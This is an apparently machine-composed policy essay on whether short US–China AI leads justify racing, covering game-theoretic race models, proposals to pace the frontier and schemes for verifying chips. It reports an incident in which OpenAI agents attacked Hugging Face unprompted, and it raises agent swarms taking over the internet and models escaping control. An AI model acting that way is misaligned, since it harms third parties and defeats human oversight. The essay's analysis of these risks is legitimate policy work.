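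After leaving his White House post, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts", according to the newsletter Market Briefs. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, he again warned of losing, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

The symmetry objection is that if nobody can keep a lead, China can't keep one either. If a rule let a Chinese company take first place, American companies should catch up within months too. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what good it does to reach AGI first and then "stand by while they catch up". Arbel and Tokson expect "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead", because knowledge about AI leaks quickly. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the large AI companies, predicted in January 2025 that the two countries would end in a tie.

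Sacks's remark about competing models need not conflict with his fear of China, because the United States might stay ahead even if no American company can pull ahead of the others. But this doesn't explain why losing a lead of six to nine months would be a lasting defeat.

The United States might also catch up from second place faster than China did. An American follower would probably have more chips than a Chinese one, and Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese laboratories usually publish their methods. Catching up would take longer if Beijing used its proposed export licences to keep a leading model in China.

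### What a month is worth

Let *L* be the number of months before a rival matches an advance, and *V*(*L*) the value of having it first. A rule that shortens the lead by *d* months costs

*V*(*L*) − *V*(*L* − *d*),

and racing that adds *d* months gains

*V*(*L* + *d*) − *V*(*L*).

The simplest assumption is that a lead's value is proportional to its length, so *V*(*L*) = *v* × *L*. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes something close to this in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025). He sees no finish line and expects better AI to bring "a proportionate advantage" in growth and national power. This is consistent with his wanting governments to remove obstacles to AI, since a proportionate advantage is still worth having.

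Suppose an advance is worth $10 billion a month to the country that has it alone. A six-month lead is then worth $60 billion, and a rule that cuts it to five months costs $10 billion. If the same rule reduces the chance of a $2 trillion accident by one percentage point, it saves $20 billion on average and is worth having. Even going from six months ahead to six months behind would cost the United States $120 billion. A country that keeps making the next advance first collects the benefit each time, so a string of short leads can be worth a lot. But a government can still weigh the value of each month against safety.

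The calculation changes if a lead becomes decisive after *T* months. Then *V*(*L*) is zero when *L* is below *T* and a very large amount *W* otherwise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this claim in a 2024 essay. According to AI Law Wiki's summary of the essay, *Situational Awareness*, he thought a lead of even months could be militarily overwhelming.

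With a six-month lead and *T* = 5, a one-month delay would be harmless and a two-month delay would lose everything. With *T* = 9, the lead was never going to be decisive, so neither delay would matter. Nobody knows *T*. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months, each extra month adds a 1-in-24 chance of winning *W*, and the expected value is

*W* × *L* / 24.

This is again a straight line, and a steep one if *W* is enormous. So someone who believes in a threshold can reasonably say that every month counts, even without knowing where it is. They should also accept that, on these numbers, a six-month lead has a 75% chance of deciding nothing.

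A lead is also decisive only if the leader uses it. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Gwern lists other possibilities, from sabotaging Chinese AI programmes to licensing the technology to Beijing, and challenges supporters of a race to say which they would choose. A government that would do none of these things may gain little more from its lead than a period of faster growth.

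It might still fear that its rival would be less restrained. That is a good reason to avoid falling far behind, but staying roughly level would be enough.

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a short lead that mattered. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* says America's brief dominance was enough to win the Second World War, although its enemies soon had the bomb too. The United States was already at war with Japan and was willing to use the weapon. It then had a four-year monopoly, much longer than any lead measured in AI, but did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

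### Could a temporary lead become durable?

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei gave a reason why a short lead might be worth racing for. AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems, so a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether an American monopoly on powerful AI would last. He also thought that if both the United States and China had such AI, the balance between them might not hold, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses.

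Faster research does not by itself make a lead longer. If each new level of AI speeds up work on the next, and a follower goes through the same stages six months later, the lead remains six months.

| Level of AI | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| 2 | Month 8 | Month 14 |
| 3 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| 4 | Month 14 | Month 20 |
| 5 | Month 15 | Month 21 |

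The lag is always six months, but by month 15 the leader is three levels ahead instead of one. Self-improving AI would therefore make each month of lead more valuable. The lead would grow in months only if the follower progressed more slowly than the leader had at the same level, perhaps because it had fewer chips on which to run its AI researchers. Amodei's argument includes this step, since he was asking for controls that would deny China millions of chips.

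Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would be so explosive. They point out that returns to research usually diminish and that large increases in computing power have produced only steady gains. They expect hardware and electricity to become the main limits, and think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

If AI were already speeding up research mainly for the leaders, the capability gap should be widening even if the lag in months stayed the same. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show no clear widening.

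These figures cover only released models, so they can't measure how much AI is speeding up work inside the laboratories. Followers can also use AI in their own research, which would speed up both sides and leave the lag unchanged. The 2026 evidence therefore gives Amodei's prediction little support but doesn't refute it, because he was describing AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything.

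Graylin also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at cyber security as Anthropic's Mythos. This suggests that one company's lead over another is brief, but both companies are American, so it is very weak evidence about how long a country's lead lasts.

### Safety margins and standards

A lead could also give a developer time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner (2024) considered controlling AI much smarter than humans an unsolved problem and thought things could easily go wrong while AI was rapidly improving itself. A developer six months ahead could pause for up to six months to fix a problem without losing first place, whereas one a week ahead would be under pressure to continue.

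This is a sensible reason to want a lead, but it also supports rules that use the lead for safety. Someone who values a six-month lead as a safety margin can't object to every month of testing just because it shortens the lead. How a country gets the lead matters too. If a developer gains three months by skipping four months of safety work, doing that work later would use up the three months and one more. Chip controls can increase a lead without making American developers hurry, which may be why Amodei can favour both strict controls and compulsory safety tests.

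Others value a lead for the influence it brings. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 claimed that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape the rules that govern it, though it admitted that Chinese models were not far behind.

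Alibaba's Qwen models gained a large following while American companies had the best models. According to Graylin, Qwen has had more than 700 million downloads, and developers have built 180,000 other models on it. Price and openness evidently mattered more to those users than being first. Early products can set standards that last after rivals have caught up, particularly if customers build their software around them, but a government that wants influence over standards might do better to encourage good open American models than to cut a month of testing.

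### Why a close race is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the "enmity" between teams, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

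Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team must cut its precautions to just below *s* − Δ. That is worthwhile only if its chance of success would exceed *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The leader therefore cuts its own precautions until the second team has no reason to try, which happens at

*s* = Δ / *e*,

or takes full precautions if Δ is at least *e*.

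| Leader's margin (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's precautions (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

A smaller lead makes the race more dangerous only if the fear of losing stays the same. If rivals can catch up quickly, that fear should also shrink, since the losing team will soon have the technology too. In this model, the race is most dangerous when it is close and each team treats defeat as final. Politicians encourage those conditions when they describe a lead of a few months as a matter of national survival.

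Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually mean more risk, and that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk too. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability and 67% if both teams know both. The exact percentages mean little for policy, because the model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions and that the race ends at the first success. The model also leaves out governments, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a rule makes every team take precautions.

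Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend this approach to two governments that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They too find that near-equality favours racing, while a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on such AI.

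### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that the first country with AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage, and argue that this would make racing extremely dangerous for three reasons. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres first. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would threaten the country that built it. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own democracy.

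The lead disappears if a rival's spies can steal the leader's work, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each does best by doing what the other does. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

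Supporters of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view by assigning a value of 4 to racing alone and 3 to each country if both hold back. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on whether a country would want to race if it knew that its rival would not. Racing alone gains less, and is harder to justify given the risks, if rivals catch up within months. But some governments would accept considerable risk if racing would permanently end Chinese competition.

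The two papers offer much less argument against ordinary competition. Katzke and Futerman explicitly accept that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage over China without racing to build the most powerful AI possible.

Calling the competition a race may also help create one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the ideas of imminent AGI, a sudden take-off and a decisive advantage became popular with American officials after ChatGPT's release. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 chapter that contrasts the rhetoric about the race with reality. Arbel and Tokson explain how the race could become real as each country treats the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response.

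### Adoption and invention

Being first may matter less than using AI widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe developed this view by comparing AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that gradually changed the whole economy. Katzke and Futerman draw on their work to argue that a country can remain competitive without being at the technological frontier. They add that if AI improves gradually, its benefits will spread across borders, and the leader will probably never get far enough ahead to dominate.

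Suppose the best American model adds $100 a day to a firm's output and 20% of American firms use it, while a Chinese model adds $90 and 30% of Chinese firms use it. The average gain across all firms is then $20 a day per firm in the United States and $27 in China. The American model would have to add $135 a day to match China's average gain at current adoption rates, and a few months of progress might not be enough for that.

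The same problem can affect armies. Graylin writes that approving a model for the most sensitive American military systems can take over 12 months, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old version of Claude. If American models are six months ahead but take a year to reach the armed forces, a Chinese army that adopts new models within six months will have models at least as good. Graylin says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, but doesn't say how long they take to adopt a model.

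Widespread adoption matters less where a few experts can achieve a lot with a model. An intelligence agency could use a new model to find valuable software flaws even if few businesses used it. And if AI could do most research by itself, a laboratory might benefit from it long before most businesses reorganised their work. Ding's view is therefore more convincing about national wealth than about cyberattacks or self-improving AI.

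Broad rules on everyday uses of AI could slow its adoption, but Graylin thinks reasonable safety rules would speed it up by making the public less afraid of AI. A law that applies only to the developers of the largest models should have a smaller direct effect on adoption either way.

### Which beliefs fit together?

People can disagree about how long a lead lasts if the leader doesn't interfere with its rivals, and about whether being first is decisive.

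| | First arrival is decisive | First arrival is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| **Leads last** | Protect the lead with chip controls and security; race only if the risk of disaster is smaller than the danger of losing | Compete as in other important industries, and weigh each rule's benefits against the lost lead |
| **Leads are short** | Even small delays matter, but a close race is very dangerous; the case for racing and the case for mutual restraint are both strong | Neither racing nor fear of losing the lead counts for much; judge rules mainly on safety and cost, and promote adoption |

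These four positions are all consistent. The measured lags favour the bottom row for existing models, but they can't show whether some future capability will be decisive.

An argument is inconsistent if it treats a few months' lead as unimportant when judging one policy and decisive when judging another. Suppose a critic dismisses chip controls because they delay China by only three months, then opposes a safety rule because it would delay American companies by one month. If a few months are decisive, the three gained from chip controls could matter a great deal, and if they aren't, the one lost to the safety rule is a small loss. The critic can still oppose both policies but needs another reason, such as evidence that chip controls strengthen Huawei or that the safety rule prevents very few accidents.

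Supporters of regulation make the same mistake if they call a month's delay to American releases trivial and a month's delay to Chinese developers vital without explaining why one month matters more than the other. One possible reason is that the American delay allows time for safety tests, which benefit people in both countries if they prevent a disaster.

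## Does fast catch-up favour international agreements over acting alone?

Fast catch-up only partly favours international agreements. If rivals catch up within months, a country that pauses alone gains little time, which is a good reason to seek an agreement. But a short lag also makes an agreement harder to keep, because the agreement has to bind more developers and a cheater can gain more. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about incidents, but not to limit AI development.

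### Why a pause might have to be shared

Suppose American developers are about to build a model that could take over whole computer networks, and the US government stops them. If an independent Chinese developer is six months behind, the pause delays the danger by six months. A longer delay requires the Chinese developer to stop too, and eventually everyone else who could build such a model.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) make this argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Both worked at MIRI but wrote in their own names. They think that coordination against catastrophic risks has to be "global and broadly encompassing". But they add that the United States might not need an agreement if strong chip controls and very good security for model weights preserved its lead, because it could then control frontier development through domestic law, at least for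 a while. Their case for an agreement therefore depends on other countries being able to catch up.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow AI development alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the same view among lab leaders.

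Dario Amodei borrowed the phrase two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

### A ceiling or a speed limit

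The frontier lab employees made the smallest request, which was for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing progress across the frontier. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, according to Fortune (2026). Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

Amodei wants an actual slowdown and proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he opposes a pause in training, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable"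 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing. Governments would require chips to halt after a fixed number of operations, keep a worldwide register of chips, and limit how many chips factories could make.

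A ceiling on AI capability and a limit on the speed of development would affect the American lead differently. Suppose China is six months behind. If both countries accept a ceiling that American models have already reached, China catches up in six months. If they instead agree to develop AI at half their previous speed, the gap in ability stays the same and the lag doubles to twelve months. Amodei can therefore claim that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. The difference also suggests that China would prefer a ceiling and the United States a speed limit, so they could disagree about the remedy even if they agreed on the danger.

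### How a short lag helps a cheater

A country that secretly keeps working during a pause gains more if it started close behind. The table assumes that the leader stops completely and that the cheater continues at its old speed.

| Cheater's lag at the start | After a one-year pause | After a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months ahead | 18 months ahead |
| 30 months | 18 months behind | 6 months behind |

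Toner, Xiao and Ding put China's lag in 2023 at about 30 months. The United States could then have agreed to pause for two years and stayed ahead even if China had cheated. With the shorter lags of 2026, it would lose its lead within months.

The table overstates the danger if the cheater depends on copying. A developer who works half as fast without new American models to learn from would need up to twelve months to make the progress that used to take six. For the same reason, an American pause could gain more time than the measured lag, even without an agreement.

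NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, claims that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In its view, American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese ones did not. Its evidence is an analogy with German and Soviet conduct under earlier treaties, which doesn't establish what Beijing would do about AI. But this asymmetry in enforcement is a good reason to insist on inspections.

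NIPP also argues that a slowdown favours China because China is behind. This is true of a ceiling, or of any limit that only one side obeys, but not of an equal speed limit that both obey.

### How many developers would an agreement have to bind?

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in the two countries and cites this small number as a sign that rules are still possible. Without government enforcement, two dozen would still be a lot. If each laboratory had an independent 95% chance of complying, there would be only a 29% chance that all 24 would, compared with 90% for two laboratories. Most proposals therefore bind governments and leave each one to police its own companies.

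An agreement must also cover more developers the longer it lasts, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reproduce a given capability. Even if that requirement fell by only two-thirds a year, the parties would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations to roughly the size of DeepSeek's V3 run within three years to keep restricting the same capability. Dozens of companies could afford a run of that size.

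Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under an agreement, since some ideas can be shown to work only in large training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that any fixed limit would still become outdated, and want a panel of experts to revise it regularly. The parties would then have to agree on a new limit every year or so, and each one would affect more companies than the last.

### Why most proposals rely on chips

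Inspectors can't count ideas or copies of a model's weights, but large training runs need thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each item on the nuclear technology control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

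NIPP objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, so negotiators can't count and cap it like missiles. Counting chips avoids only part of this problem. Having a missile can be enough to break a treaty, but the same chip can process hotel bookings or train a banned model. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what the chips were doing, which is harder than counting them.

### One scheme, step by step

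Scher and Thiergart describe how the United States and China could check that neither was training a model above an agreed limit.

| Step | What inspectors do | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Check each government's list of chips and data centres by visiting the sites or monitoring the factories | Chips that a government leaves off the list |
| Tracking | Make sure that chips stay where they are, using cameras or signals from the chips | Chips that send a false location |
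| Exclusion | Set aside sites with too few AI chips for a large training run | Small sites that train one model together |
| Inspection | Check how the remaining sites use their chips | Banned training disguised as permitted work |

The initial declaration would be awkward for China because some of its companies have bought chips that American law forbids them to have, and they would be reluctant to list those chips without an amnesty. Leaving them out would matter because, at the per-chip speed of DeepSeek's V3 training, the 50,000 or so chips that smugglers reportedly brought in during a few months of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks.

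Inspectors could track a chip remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. However, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can put it in another device near the inspectors' server and move the real chip elsewhere.

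Excluding small sites saves inspectors a lot of work, but it is risky because developers are learning to train one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. At V3's pace, one such site would need almost two years for 10²⁶ operations, while ten would need about ten weeks. This is also why they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

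At the large sites, each operator would keep a record of its chips' jobs, and inspectors would repeat a sample of them to check it. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 85 million of those hours at V3's pace. Inspectors would therefore have to account for over 90% of the chips' time to rule out a single banned run. They would also need a computer centre that both governments trusted, because the repeated jobs would contain company secrets.

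A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could let chips exchange data quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with chips outside the group. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology. The limit would do less to stop improvements that developers make after the main training run, and they accept that future agreements may have to cover those too.

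Automatic monitoring is further off than some proposals suggest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only if the operator is not trying to hide it. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, a site running 1,000 such jobs a month would set off 50 false alarms.

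Ansari cites an estimate that chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If governments started in late 2026, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Meanwhile, chipmaking is spreading to more companies, which will make it harder to put such features in every chip.

Physical inspections could start at once, as Scher and Thiergart stress, and could replace much of the missing technology. The obstacle is political, because American companies would have to let Chinese inspectors into the buildings where they keep their most valuable models, and Chinese companies would have to admit American ones.

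### Belfield's alternative

Belfield models his proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would certify countries that properly regulate their own frontier developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only certified countries could import the best chips. Each chip would first get a unique number in a registry. Auditors would later trace chips from owner to owner, and security features inside the chips would be added last.

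The main difference is why governments would take part. A government accepts inspectors under Scher and Thiergart's scheme because its rival does too, and under Belfield's because it wants chips. Belfield's design suits countries such as Malaysia, which import all their advanced chips and have no frontier developers to protect. It could also limit the number of uninspected countries as AI gets cheaper.

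An offer of imported chips might not persuade China to accept foreign inspectors, because Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 and is building up Huawei. Including Nvidia's newest chips would make the offer more tempting, but the United States would then be helping its closest competitor.

Belfield takes 10²⁶ operations as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny, but no released Chinese model had reached it by October 2026. An agreement with that threshold would therefore bind American developers and leave Chinese ones almost free. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals become much less compelling if algorithms improve a lot or developers can spread training across many sites. Both have been happening, although the largest training runs still use far more chips than other developers can get.

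### Acting alone to set an example

A country or company can also go first and hope that others follow. Anthropic admitted outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and in November Amodei announced further voluntary steps. He calls this approach a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

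The example spread quickly within the United States. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI also promised to let in evaluators, and Amodei says the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies encouraged something similar. But letting in evaluators only slightly reduces a company's lead, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy an actual slowdown. Chinese developers also hire mostly from a different talent pool and answer to a different government, so the pressures Amodei describes would affect them less.

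Going first might also make an agreement easier to negotiate. If evaluators work inside American companies for a year without leaking secrets, American negotiators will have a tested method to propose to Beijing. They could not propose it if their own companies had refused to let evaluators in.

### Chip controls as leverage

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Scher and Thiergart offer some support for this, since controls concentrate chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments that must take part. Controls also limit how far China could get by cheating.

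But the United States can bargain with the controls only if it is willing to relax them in return for something. If it intends to keep them whatever China does, they may still make an agreement safer, but they give China no reason to sign one. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump told Fox News in November that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. On those terms, China could get the chips by waiting, without signing an agreement.

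Export controls can also make an agreement harder to verify in the long run, because the more Chinese companies rely on Huawei chips, the more inspectors have to depend on Chinese factory records. A government that expects to need an agreement soon should worry less about this than one that expects to need it in ten years.

Amodei's language may be another obstacle. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their talks on nuclear arms. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. The newspaper might have objected to milder wording too, since the plan does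 include keeping China short of chips.

### Preparing for the spread instead

Helen Toner, who co-wrote a 2023 piece calling fears of Chinese AI overblown, argued in a 2025 essay that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading is the wrong approach to misuse, because they soon become cheap to reproduce. She proposed instead using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to almost everyone.

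In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues suggest that such preparation might involve three kinds of measures, which avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. For attacks on hospital computers, these could mean prosecuting people who sell attack tools, fixing software flaws and keeping backups.

Adaptation doesn't require a treaty or trust in the Chinese government, and much of it would be worthwhile even if the predicted danger never came. It works less well when a defence, such as a vaccine factory, takes longer to build than the buffer lasts. It also offers little protection if the danger comes from a leader's model escaping control, because the harm could occur before the buffer begins.

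If the leader slows down alone, the buffer before others catch up gets shorter. Suppose an American company would finish a model in January that finds serious software flaws, and an open Chinese model would match it in July. Defenders could use the American model for six months before attackers had an equivalent. If the American company waits until April and the Chinese developer, working independently, still finishes in July, defenders have the same time to prepare but can use the American model for only three months of it.

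An agreement that slowed both developers equally would avoid this, as would letting the leader continue while it gave defenders early access. The second option is easier to arrange, so someone mainly worried about misuse has a reason to prefer it. Someone who fears losing control of the leader's own model would want the agreement.

### Where the talks between the US and China stand

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The details may still have been unsettled on 20 October, when an AP report carried by Boston 25 News described a notification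 system as an American proposal.

Such a channel could be useful. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. A quick message could have explained what had happened and helped the company stop the intrusion. But a government would use the channel after something had gone wrong, and having one would not prevent either country from building a more dangerous model.

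Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

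An agreement on AI development would need at least a limit on what each country may build, a declaration of the chips each has, and a way for each to check the other. Neither meeting produced any of these. A promise to keep AI under human control is too vague for an inspector to test, and each government could sincerely claim to be keeping it.

Neither government was preparing to slow down. Alberto reports that Trump had rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington published its rule against Chinese use of American chips in third countries, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in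 December, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.
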